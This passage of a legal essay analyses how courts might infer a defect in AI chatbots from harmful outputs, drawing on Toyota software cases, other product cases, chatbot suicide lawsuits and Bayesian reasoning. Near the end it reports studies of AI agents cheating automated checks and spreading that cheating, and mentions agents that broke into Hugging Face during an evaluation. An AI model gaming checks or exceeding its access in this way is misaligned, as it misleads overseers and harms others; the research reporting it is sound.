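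The jury would weigh the 45 dangerous conversations that the monitor prevented against the mistaken interruptions and the cost, allowing for how common each kind of conversation is in practice. The developer might argue that simulated users behave differently from real ones, or that interruptions would drive desperate people away from a chatbot that usually helps them. More testing could help resolve both points. Nobody would need to know why the chatbot encouraged suicide in the 50 conversations, or why the monitor missed five.

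Internal documents can strengthen this evidence. Sharkey notes that plaintiffs could rely on developers' choices in cleaning the training data, setting the training parameters and testing the model. An email rejecting a monitor because it would reduce the time people spent on the app would be very damaging to the developer. Manufacturers can also have a duty to warn of dangers they discover after a sale, so the family could ask what the developer learned from earlier complaints.

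Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that an AI system's opacity need not defeat a claim, because whether conduct was reasonable or a design was defective does not depend on how the system reached its decision. Ramakrishnan takes a similar view of negligence. Courts judge car manufacturers by their policies, release decisions and fatality rates, and they judge human mistakes without explaining what happened in the person's brain.

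Lawyers already plead cases this way. JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* describes a suit over a teenager's suicide in which the parents allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

The family must also connect the missing precaution to the death. Weil argues that opacity makes this difficult, because proving that a developer carelessly skipped a test does not prove that the test would have prevented the harmful output. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when they have strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a factfinder may conclude that the negligence caused it. A court could apply that reasoning to a developer that never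 tested its chatbot on suicidal users.

Strict liability might even make causation harder to prove, since the judge might have no evidence of carelessness to justify being lenient about that proof. Ramakrishnan calls this possibility speculative. The family could run the saved transcript through a monitor and find the message at which it would have intervened, although nobody could be sure that the man would then have lived.

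Direct proof fails when nobody can identify a better design. If every available monitor would have missed the conversation, and rival models encourage suicide just as often, the family has no alternative to show the jury. The malfunction doctrine would still let the family argue that the output is evidence of a defect, but the same facts suggest that careful developers' models produce such outputs too. The doctrine is more useful when a better design probably exists but the family cannot afford to prove it. Obtaining a monitor and running 20,000 conversations takes money and expert help, and Ramakrishnan expects experts to be scarce.

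### What the public learns from lawsuits

Making families look for evidence of fault may help other people. Ramakrishnan discusses a 2022 article by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that negligence is better than strict liability at revealing dangerous corporate behaviour. A plaintiff who has to prove fault has a reason to look for internal warnings, rejected precautions and decisions that put profit before safety. The publicity can harm the company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. A family that can reach a jury with only a transcript has less reason to look for this evidence.

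Ramakrishnan cites some evidence, though it comes from other industries rather than AI development. Conor Dwyer Reynolds found in 2016 that private litigators had a direct investigative role in starting car recalls. Reynolds argued that the risk-utility test encourages such investigation, because plaintiffs usually have to hire an engineer to examine the design. Other studies, of corporate offenders, suggest that damage to a company's reputation deters misconduct more than the money it loses in lawsuits.

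Sharkey also values lawsuits as a source of information. Clinical trials cannot reveal every risk of a new drug, and patients' lawsuits can push the manufacturer to report dangers that appear only after many more people have taken it. Sharkey thinks AI lawsuits could do the same until regulators know enough to write good rules.

Ramakrishnan answers Jacob and Shapira with the moral objection to making an injured person pay for the investigation. Ramakrishnan also argues that plaintiffs will look for evidence of carelessness anyway, because proof of outrageous conduct can bring punitive damages and tends to increase awards for pain and suffering. As Ramakrishnan points out, the Raine complaint and several others against OpenAI already make specific allegations about rushed safety testing.

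The complaints are weaker evidence than the argument about damages. Those families could not rely on an inference of breach, so they had to allege specific failures whether or not they hoped for punitive damages. Their complaints cannot show how much investigation a family would pay for if the transcript alone were enough to get the case to a jury.

### Whether developers would investigate their own models

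Liability can also make companies avoid learning about risks. If a safety test reveals a danger, plaintiffs can use it as evidence that the product can cause that kind of harm and that the company knew. Ramakrishnan notes that regulators can often require testing or disclosure from manufacturers of other dangerous products, but sees no comparable regime for AI. This makes Sharkey's comparison with drugs less reassuring, because a drug company must run clinical trials before selling a drug, even if it fears the results.

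Negligence does more than strict liability to discourage a company from recording what it knew, because that knowledge can prove fault. Such records matter less under strict liability, though they could still support punitive damages. But strict liability gives the company a stronger reason to avoid evidence that its model caused harm, since causation may be the only issue it can still dispute.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If the developer keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own servers, its logs may show who used the model in a cyberattack. If it publishes them, anyone can run the model elsewhere, and victims may never prove which model the attackers used. This gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier release under both negligence and strict liability.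 But under negligence a jury might find that choice careless, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate that strict liability does not provide.

A presumption of defect based on a harmful output would make some kinds of ignorance less useful to developers. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that never tested how its chatbot responded to suicidal users might leave the family with little evidence. If the transcript raised a presumption, the developer would have little evidence to rebut it. It would still have reason to fear tests that revealed a problem it then failed to fix. It might also delete conversations sooner, because the family could not invoke the presumption without a record of what the chatbot wrote. The EU's presumption against companies that fail to disclose evidence would reduce that incentive only if it also covered evidence they had destroyed.

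The presumption might do little to encourage research into why models produce harmful outputs. If a developer can rebut it with either an explanation or evidence of care, evidence of care will usually be the safer choice. Test reports are relatively cheap, while research on a single output may find nothing or may find a defect. A company could also commission several explanations and present only the most favourable one. Developers would probably test more and keep better records, though they would write some of those records mainly for a future jury.

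If courts accepted only an explanation as rebuttal, developers that could not explain their models would always lose, as they would under strict liability. Under Weil's proposal, an explanation would not excuse the developer, so research on a model's internals would reduce its liability only if it helped prevent harm. This would favour research that makes models safer over research that makes them easier to defend in court, although a better monitor might still prevent more harm for less money. Weil's argument rests on economic theory and Ramakrishnan's evidence comes from other industries, so we can only predict how AI developers would respond.

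Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could discourage developers from remaining ignorant of the harm their models cause. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough, and concludes that the law should require frontier developers to investigate their models' risks and should empower independent parties to check their work before anyone is hurt.

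## What courts have inferred when software failed without a known cause

When a company keeps few records of its product's failures, injured people have less evidence, but the lack of records can also help their case. In 2011 an official investigation found nothing wrong with Toyota's electronics. In October 2013 a federal judge in California ruled that a jury could infer a defect in a Toyota Camry's software, although no expert could identify the bug that caused the crash. One reason for the ruling was that the software kept no record of its own failures.

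### The search for an electronic fault

In a car with electronic throttle control, sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the accelerator, and a computer uses that measurement to control the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Some drivers of Toyotas with this system reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. In 2010 members of Congress asked whether the electronics could be responsible, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration brought in NASA engineers to find out.

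According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), engineers in the ten-month study analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation to see whether they would surge. They found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous acceleration at high speed. The only known causes were mechanical. Some accelerator pedals stuck, and floor mats trapped others. Toyota had already recalled nearly eight million vehicles for these two defects. The regulator also planned research on pedal design, because drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake.

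The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes NASA's more careful statement that a failure to find proof did not mean that the electronics could not cause the problem. NASA's caution was justified because the software left no record of its own failures, so engineers looking for bugs that might make a car accelerate had no way to check what the software had done in a particular crash.

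### Ida St. John's Camry

On 15 April 2009 Ida St. John stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school in Columbus, Georgia. She was 83, according to Claims Journal (2013). She later testified that when she took her foot off the brake to turn right, the car "just went wild" and kept speeding up as she braked. It crossed the school grounds and hit a tree, then a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. She sued Toyota but died before trial, and her estate continued the case. Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal.

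The estate's experts read the Camry's source code and criticised it heavily. The software was divided into separate programs, called tasks. Bugs could corrupt the computer's memory, which could stop a task, and most tasks could stop without the car detecting it. One large task, known in the case as Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and switched on the car's fail-safes. If Task X stopped, the throttle stayed where it was.

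A frozen throttle did not explain this crash, because St. John had been waiting at a stop sign with the throttle almost closed. Freezing it there would have left the engine idling, so the estate needed a fault that could open it.

In May 2013 the experts thought they had found a cause. Under certain conditions, a bug could override the calculated throttle angle and set it to 84 degrees, or fully open. But the deadline for initial expert reports had passed a month earlier, and Michael Barr, one of the experts, did not set out the theory in full until August. Selna (2013), in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc*, struck out Barr's new report because it was late. Judge Selna later barred every expert from discussing the bug because they could have tested it and had not, so the case went ahead without a known cause.

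That October, Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, allowed a design-defect claim to go to a jury. Georgia law governed the case, and Georgia courts do not require a plaintiff to name the exact defect. They had allowed circumstantial proof of manufacturing defects when the accident destroyed the evidence, as when a blowout destroyed the part of a tyre that had failed. No published Georgia decision had extended this to design defects. Selna predicted that the state's supreme court would do so here, because software that does not record its failures, much like the blowout, leaves a plaintiff without direct evidence of what failed. The estate suing Toyota did not have "to trace the untraceable". An empty log of software failures would have helped Toyota, but the Camry kept no such log, so the lack of an identified failure was "merely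 inconclusive".

Toyota objected that the malfunction doctrine requires a plaintiff to rule out other causes, and that the estate's own experts could not rule out driver error. Selna answered that this was for the jury to decide. If jurors believed that St. John had not touched the accelerator, that finding would both establish that the car malfunctioned and rule out driver error.

Selna distinguished several earlier cases that plaintiffs had lost. In those cases everyone agreed that a truck's brakes or a car's airbags had failed, and the dispute was about why. In one of them, a bad repair or a heavy trailer could have explained the brake failure as well as a defect could. This distinction does not help the family in the chatbot case, because their transcript establishes what the chatbot wrote but leaves in dispute whether that was a malfunction and what caused it. St. John's testimony could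 help a jury decide the cause because the main alternative explanation was something she might have done. A transcript may show that the user did nothing unusual, but it cannot show what happened inside the model.

### What the estate still had to prove

Selna did not let the experts say that software had caused the crash. They had identified many faults that could have caused it, but he found too wide a gap "between mere possibility and a reasonable certainty of cause". St. John's account connected their general criticisms of the software to this particular crash, but the experts could only assume that she was telling the truth. The jurors could still conclude that software was the cause, because they could decide whether to believe her.

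Besides the crash and the driver's account, the estate had experts who testified that Toyota did not follow a coding standard that two other major carmakers used to reduce bugs. The signals from both accelerator sensors passed through a single converter, so one fault there could produce matching wrong readings. The experts also described a brake override that would have compared the brake with the actual throttle position, and a braking system that would have kept its power assistance with the throttle open. Georgia uses the risk-utility test for design defects, so the jury could weigh Toyota's design against these alternatives. A family with only a transcript would have no comparable evidence.

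Another judge might have ended the case by following *Justice v. Ford Motor Co.* (2012), in which a federal court in Georgia ruled against the owners of a car that caught fire in their garage because their expert would not say that a defect had caused the fire. Selna wrote that the decision would have settled the St. John case if it had bound him, but he thought it misstated Georgia law. His own ruling was a trial judge's prediction of how another state's courts would rule, and he confined it to the "unique facts" before him.

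The ruling is also in some tension with *Coates*, in which Porter refused the inference because the car was still available to inspect. Toyota's source code was available too, yet Selna allowed the inference. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the inference depends on how thoroughly the plaintiff investigated, since the estate's experts had studied the code at length and Coates had left obvious tests undone. On that reading, a family whose experts have thoroughly tested a model without finding the cause is closer to St. John than to Coates. However, Porter did not say that the plaintiff's effort mattered, and his wording would support a stricter rule.

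### Two jury verdicts in the same month

On 10 October 2013 a Los Angeles jury found for Toyota in a similar case, the first of California's coordinated state cases to go to trial. Noriko Uno had died in a crash in her 2006 Camry. Bowman and Brooke, a law firm that defends manufacturers, reports that the jury awarded $10 million against another defendant, Olga Bello.

Two weeks later, a jury in Oklahoma City found against Toyota over a 2007 Camry crash that injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger. *Jury Finds 'Reckless Disregard' in Toyota Unintended-Acceleration Death* reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which made punitive damages possible. Toyota settled before the jury could set them.

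According to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013), this was the first trial over unintended acceleration in which the plaintiffs supported their case with extensive expert testimony about the source code. Barr was again one of the experts. He had started by reading NASA's report as an outsider, but the lawsuits gave him access to Toyota's code, and he had led a team of seven engineers in reviewing it since January 2012 (Barr, 2013, *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*).

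Barr could say more about the cause of the crash in Oklahoma than in the St. John case. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety consultancy, reports that he concluded a software task that stopped running had more likely than not caused it. Bookout's car was already moving, so a throttle stuck open could explain why it did not slow down. Her lawyer said that skid marks showed she had been braking, which made it harder for Toyota to argue that she had pressed the wrong pedal.

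*Bookout* supports the malfunction doctrine less than it may seem to, because the jury did not have to infer an unknown defect. An expert described a mechanism and said that it had probably caused the crash. Still, nobody could recover a record of the task stopping in Bookout's car or say for certain what had made it stop. The experts explained how the software could fail in this way, and the skid marks helped to show that it had. Plaintiffs suing an AI developer might make a similar case if they could show that a model tends to encourage despairing users, even if they could not explain every word of one conversation.

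We also can't tell from the verdict which evidence persuaded the jury, because jurors don't give reasons. They may have been influenced by the skid marks, the quality of the code or Toyota's handling of earlier complaints. The verdict doesn't refute NASA's findings either. The two groups of engineers had different access and different tasks, and an expert in a civil trial only has to show that a cause is more likely than not.

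### A lawn tractor

The Connecticut Supreme Court set stricter limits in a case about a John Deere lawn tractor. In July 2003, Roula Kallivrousis stopped mowing because the engine was running roughly. She parked the tractor in the garage, and it backfired when she switched it off. About an hour and a half later, she noticed an odd smell, searched for five minutes, found nothing and drove away. The garage then caught fire, and much of the house burned. The family's insurer paid for the damage and sued Deere, and a jury awarded the insurer $749,642.69.

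*Metropolitan Property & Casualty Insurance Co. v. Deere & Co.* (Zarella, 2011) reversed the verdict. Justice Zarella accepted that the jury could infer that the fire had started in the tractor, probably through an electrical failure, but he found no evidence that the fault had existed when Deere sold the tractor. The family had owned it for five years, and it had run well until a tune-up in late 2002. About 30% of its electrical system survived the fire, and the insurer's own expert found no defect in those parts.

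Zarella also allows a plaintiff to rely on the malfunction doctrine if the accident points to a defect and the defect most likely dates from before the sale. These conditions are much like the Restatement's. Useful evidence includes the product's history, its age, how it failed, and whether similar products have failed the same way. The plaintiff does not have to rule out every far-fetched alternative cause.

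His reasons for caution also apply to products other than tractors. Losing the evidence does not make a defect more probable, since the missing parts might have shown that the product was sound. The loss can also hurt the manufacturer, which may no longer be able to prove that nothing was wrong. A court that allows the inference simply because the best evidence is missing gives the plaintiff an advantage without learning anything about the accident. The same reasoning applies when the evidence is unavailable because an AI model is opaque.

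Some of Zarella's other requirements fit software less well. If a product is no longer new and has worked properly, the plaintiff must offer some explanation for why it ran without trouble and then failed. This makes sense for a tractor, because years of good service suggest that wear or a repair introduced the fault. Software does not wear out. A chatbot could be flawed from the first day and still handle a million conversations safely before it encourages a suicide, either because that conversation was different or because the model happened to generate different words.

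For the same reason, a family may find it easier to show that a flaw existed at release, provided that nobody has changed the model since. Zarella's first requirement, that the event ordinarily does not happen without a defect, is harder to meet. People know that parked lawn tractors do not normally catch fire, but there is no comparable common knowledge about what language models without defects do over millions of conversations.

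### A surgical robot

Roland Mracek, the patient whose case Beglinger discussed, lost for a more basic reason. In June 2005 his surgeon began removing his prostate with a da Vinci surgical robot. The robot displayed error messages, and neither repeated restarts nor a company representative who came to the operating room could fix it. After a delay of about 45 minutes, the surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. A week later Mracek was back in hospital with heavy bleeding, and he was left with erectile dysfunction and lasting pain.

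In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), Judge Kelly ruled for Intuitive Surgical, the robot's manufacturer, without a trial. Mracek had argued that the error messages made the defect obvious. Kelly replied that the robot was too complex for jurors to judge without an expert, and Mracek had no expert report. Pennsylvania's malfunction doctrine does not require an expert to explain how a product was defective, but Kelly found that Mracek had offered no evidence to eliminate other causes.

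That part of the ruling is open to criticism because Intuitive seems to have done little more than suggest other possible causes. Kelly quoted a rule that this is not enough for a manufacturer to win, and that the plaintiff's own evidence must point to more than one possible cause.

Barry (2010), in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, upheld the result mainly because nothing in the record would let a jury find that the robot's failure had caused Mracek's injuries. His surgeon's report described the malfunction but did not connect it to the injuries. His urologist had called the operation "very successful" apart from the erectile dysfunction, which prostate surgery can cause even when every instrument works. The decision is not binding precedent, but it reflects a standard rule. The malfunction doctrine can let a plaintiff establish a defect without direct evidence of one, but the plaintiff must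 still prove that the defect caused the harm.

The family in the chatbot case has the same problem. A jury might readily accept that a chatbot should never encourage suicide, and still doubt that the encouragement caused the death of a man who was already suicidal. Inferring that the model was defective would not prove that it caused his death. The family would have more evidence of causation than Mracek had, because weeks of messages might show the man's plans changing as the chatbot replied.

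### What plaintiffs say about AI systems

An early lawsuit over a self-driving car might have tested the inference. In December 2017, a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt and a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, collided in San Francisco. Nilsson sued General Motors for negligence, and Casey used the case to show how a court could infer fault from a robot's data. General Motors settled in 2018, so no judge or jury decided whether the car had driven carelessly or what the collision proved. The settlement does not show that the company expected to lose, because companies also settle to avoid expense and publicity.

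Plaintiffs in the chatbot suits mostly allege specific failures. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with its chatbots. She mainly claimed defective design and failure to warn, and criticised particular features of the app, including its weak age checks. Adam Raine's parents made the same kinds of claim against OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm but that nothing had stopped the conversations. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had released a model despite warnings that it was dangerously prone to agreeing with users.

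Neither Garcia nor the Raines based their claims on res ipsa loquitur or the malfunction doctrine. They had little reason to, because they could point to choices the companies had made. If a system flags hundreds of messages and nobody acts, a jury can consider that failure without knowing why the model wrote its replies.

The Raines' closest argument to the malfunction doctrine is the consumer-expectations test, which lets a jury find a defect based on how a product performed. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which jurors know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. Jurors may well think they know what to expect when a teenager tells a chatbot about suicide, but they are less likely to know how often a filter should catch an ambiguous message.

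Pleading only specific defects may be risky for families in some states. Day Pitney's *CT Supreme Court Clarifies Pleading Requirements* (2014) describes *White v. Mazda*, in which Connecticut's highest court ruled that a plaintiff who has alleged a specific defect cannot first raise the malfunction doctrine when the defendant asks for judgment without a trial. A family suing there would have to plead both theories from the start, in case its experts failed to prove the specific defect.

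California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, also alleges failures of precaution. It concerns the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Investigators at METR, an independent evaluator, have already described much of what the agents did, so the state may need to rely less on inference than a family with one unexplained conversation.

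### Whether a chatbot is a product

Toyota's software was part of a car, so the courts did not have to decide whether the software was itself a product. A chatbot's developer can argue at the start of a case that its software is not a product. If the court agrees, the plaintiff is left with a negligence claim and perhaps res ipsa loquitur.

The product liability Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a book to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that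 an algorithm that helped judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

Garcia had more success at an early stage. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her case proceed, treating the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. Her complaints about age checks and missing ways to report problems counted as claims about defects in the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the distinction in that case.

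This line could be awkward for a family relying on the malfunction doctrine, because they would be asking the court to infer a defect from the chatbot's words, and the developer would reply that the words are expression. The family's best answer is that they are using the words as evidence, as Escola used an exploding bottle, and that their complaint is about a system that produces such words when a user is suicidal. Conway's reasoning is compatible with that answer, since she accepted that design defects could lead to harmful conversations. But the answer is easier to make when the family can name a missing feature than when they can only say that something in the model must be wrong.

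### How far these cases go

These cases are few and uneven. Nilsson and Garcia settled before anyone decided the facts, and in the case with the best-known verdict for a plaintiff, an expert named a mechanism. Selna's ruling shows that a court can let a jury decide a claim over an unidentified software defect, but it depended on a driver whom jurors might believe, extensive criticism of the code and safer designs that Toyota could have used. *Deere* and *Mracek* show how such a claim fails when the plaintiff cannot trace the defect to the manufacturer or the injury to the malfunction.

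None of these courts inferred a defect from a language model's output alone. The decisions support a narrower argument, that a plaintiff should not lose merely because nobody can identify the bug, provided the plaintiff has shown what the system did, why the obvious alternative explanations are unlikely, and how the company could have built the system more safely. For an AI model, a transcript may be enough to show what the system did. The other two points require evidence about how non-defective models behave and what else could have produced the output.

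## How likely a defect is, given a harmful output

A family that asks a jury to infer a defect from a harmful output is making a claim about probability, even if nobody in the courtroom mentions a number. Its strength depends partly on how often models without defects produce the same kind of output. Bayes' rule, a theorem named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, shows what else matters:

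odds of a defect after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. The odds before the event come from the base rate, the share of comparable models that have the defect. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the event is with the defect than without it. A plaintiff who must show that a defect is more likely than not needs final odds better than even.

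### Three cases with invented numbers

Suppose 1% of models have a defect that makes them give a flagrant reply, such as encouraging a suicide, in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. Models without the defect do so in 1 of every 10 million. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so a single flagrant reply raises the probability of a defect from 1% to about 91% (the odds go from 1:99 to 1,000:99).

Counting replies gives the same answer. If 100 models, one of them defective, each have 100 million conversations, the defective model gives about 10,000 flagrant replies and the other 99 give about 990 in total. A family with one of those transcripts probably got it from the defective model.

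If only 0.01% of models have the defect and everything else stays the same, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to 1,000 to 9,999, a chance of about 9%. A flagrant reply is just as rare in a sound model as before, but sound models now outnumber defective ones by so much that they give most of the flagrant replies.

The cook who got a wrong storage time from a chatbot has weaker evidence of a defect than either family. Suppose 1% of models have a defect that raises the rate of ordinary factual errors from 10% to 20%. The likelihood ratio is 2, so one wrong answer raises the chance of a defect from 1% to about 2%.

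A court therefore cannot infer a defect solely because sound models rarely produce the harmful output. If a defect makes the output 1,000 times more likely, the court also needs reason to think that more than about one model in 1,000 has the defect before it can conclude that a defect is more likely than not. If a defect only doubles the error rate, more than a third of models would have to be defective for one error to support that conclusion.

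The 91% applies to a family that knows only about its own conversation, not to someone who hears that a popular model has at some point encouraged somebody's suicide. Over 100 million conversations, even a sound model does this about ten times, so hearing that it happened is almost no evidence of a defect. The total number of such replies would be much better evidence, because a dozen would point to a sound model and thousands to a defective one.

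### Rare injuries and careless surgeons

Lawyers have known about this problem for decades. Kaye (1979), in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*, used Bayes' rule to criticise the doctrine's standard wording, that the accident "ordinarily does not occur in the absence of negligence". Kaye contrasted two decisions of the Oregon Supreme Court. In *Brannon v. Wood* (1968), a man was paralysed from the waist down after surgery to remove a tumour. The court would not allow negligence to be inferred from the injury's rarity, and asked instead, "when it occurs, is it ordinarily the result of negligence". In *Dacus v. Miller* (1971), a patient's face was partly paralysed after ear surgery. The court thought it enough that, according to an expert, such paralysis did not ordinarily follow careful surgery, although this showed only that careful surgeons rarely cause the injury.

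In Kaye's example, nine out of ten surgeons operate carefully. The operation is so dangerous that a careful surgeon injures 80% of patients and a careless one injures 90%. Carelessness makes an injury more likely, yet the chance that an injured patient's surgeon was careless is only 11%. If careful surgeons injured 10% of patients, the chance would be exactly 50%, which is not enough for the patient to win.

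Kaye concluded that jurors who rely on accident rates should usually have to find the accident much more likely with negligence than without it. This test is better than asking only whether the accident is rare, but it can still mislead. If defects are rare, the chance of a defect can be only 9% even after a reply that a defect makes 1,000 times more likely. Kaye acknowledged such counterexamples but thought it impractical to make jurors work through the formula.

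Jurors also know that the plaintiff has offered no direct evidence. If the plaintiff could have obtained some, its absence suggests that it would not have helped. Suppose the jury starts with even odds of negligence, and a plaintiff is three times as likely to lack direct evidence if the defendant was careful as if the defendant was careless. By Kaye's calculation, negligence is then more likely than not only if the accident is more than three times as likely with negligence as without it. If nobody could have obtained the evidence, its absence means little. This reasoning gives the ruling in *Coates*, where the plaintiff had left obvious tests undone, a basis in probability as well as fairness.

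The defendant's evidence also affects how likely a defect is. In one of Kaye's examples, a pilot with about 3,000 hours of flying experience dies in a crash, and the jury should start with lower odds of negligence because of that experience. A developer's thorough safety tests would similarly lower the starting odds of a defect. But if a defendant has much better access to the evidence and offers none, the inference against it grows stronger.

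### Airliners and crab boats

To estimate how often carelessness causes a type of accident, a court has to know something about how people become careless. Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, argues that most negligent accidents come from lapses in routine precautions, such as counting the sponges before closing a wound or checking a radar screen. Grady calls these lapses compliance errors. Nobody can repeat a precaution thousands of times without a lapse, but courts usually treat each one as negligence.

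On this account, an accident is strong evidence of negligence when lapses in care are common relative to accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. In 1951 a federal court in Alaska applied res ipsa loquitur to an airliner that had disappeared in good weather. In 1965 a federal appeals court found too little evidence of negligence when a crab boat sank, also in good weather. Grady thinks the decisions are consistent. The airliner had so much safety equipment that few crashes were unavoidable, but people had to inspect and watch that equipment constantly, which gave them many chances to make mistakes. The boat was simpler, so there were fewer precautions to forget and more ways it could sink without anyone being at fault.

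Safety technology can therefore strengthen the inference, and Grady thinks it usually does. When aviation was new, an unexplained crash was weak evidence that the pilot had been careless, because planes often failed despite every care. Language models may be at a similar stage for some failures. If even careful developers don't know how to stop models from inventing facts, an invented fact is poor evidence that the developer was careless. Developers may be better able to prevent unsafe responses to suicidal users. As tests and monitors become routine, a larger share of the chatbots that encourage suicide will have developers who skipped a test or ignored an alert.

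Grady also describes a later stage in which computers take over the monitoring. If they eliminate human lapses faster than they eliminate unavoidable accidents, the inference weakens again. That could happen with chatbots once automated monitors are reliable and need little attention.

The theory covers inadvertent compliance errors, like forgetting to lock a door, so it fits only some of what families allege. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI rushed a safety evaluation, which would be a decision. A jury can judge a decision by weighing its risks and benefits, without estimating how often inadvertent errors happen.

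### Choosing the comparison

Both numbers in Bayes' rule depend on which group the court compares the defendant with. For a surgeon, Kaye suggests starting with how often local surgeons commit malpractice, then adjusting for the surgeon's medical school and training record, and for whether the operation took place early or late in a shift. Each adjustment makes the group more like the defendant but leaves fewer cases to base an estimate on.

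A court would find it harder to estimate a base rate for AI models, because there are few leading developers and no accepted count of defective models. It could compare the chatbot with all language models, with other companion apps, or with earlier models from the same company. If a third of companion apps had a serious flaw but only 1% of all models did, the choice of group could decide the case. Nobody has built 10,000 comparable models, so a base rate of 0.01% can only express how confident someone is that this model is sound, and reasonable jurors may differ.

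How rare a harmful reply looks can also depend on which conversations are counted. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a suicidal user, and flagrant replies about suicide occur only in those conversations. Using the earlier invented figures, a sound model encourages suicide in one in 10,000 of them and a defective model in one in ten. The reply looks far less rare among these conversations than among all conversations, but the likelihood ratio is 1,000 in both cases, so the inference is the same.

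Suppose, however, that the developer shows the man had spent hours in a role-play about a doomed character. In such conversations, a sound model encourages suicide once in 100 and the defective one still does so once in 10. The likelihood ratio falls to 10, and with a 1% base rate the chance of a defect drops from 91% to about 9%. A court deciding whether to accept a narrower comparison should ask whether the added detail affects sound and defective models differently. If it multiplies both rates by the same amount, the chance of a defect stays the same, however unusual the detail makes the conversation look.

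How often AI agents (models that carry out tasks) cheat can depend heavily on conditions, so the question can have several accurate answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents could cheat by passing an automated check without doing the work. When they had no earlier submissions from teammates to look at, 33% cheated. Among those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

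The percentage also depends on the denominator, so a lawyer could accurately quote very different figures to a jury. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 leading models on a cybersecurity test and found cheating in 37.1% of their passes. But the models passed only 41.5% of the time on average, and 26.1% without cheating, so they passed by cheating in about 15% of all attempts. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from the same test.

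### How often models guess

The best measurements of factual error count how often a model guesses when it does not know. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate for each model it tests. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and unanswered questions. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 25%. The original test, described in the firm's *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions in six fields, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

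In autumn 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and its Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. When the firm announced new results that October and November, it gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at their maximum effort settings.

A low rate does not necessarily mean a better model, since a model that declined every question would score 0% but be useless. In an earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

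The firm's net score accounts for this by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and ignoring refusals. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Carbon got about 59% right and between 4% and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Opus, but the cook relied on the chatbot without checking and would have been safer with Carbon.

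Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that language models guess because training and scoring reward guessing. On a test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only help. A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, guessing raises the average score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.

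If this explanation is correct, guessing results partly from choices about how to train and score models, and a plaintiff could challenge those choices directly. The explanation is less helpful to a plaintiff who relies on a single wrong answer, because if nearly every developer trains its models to guess, sound and defective models alike will produce made-up answers, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

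### How often agents cheat

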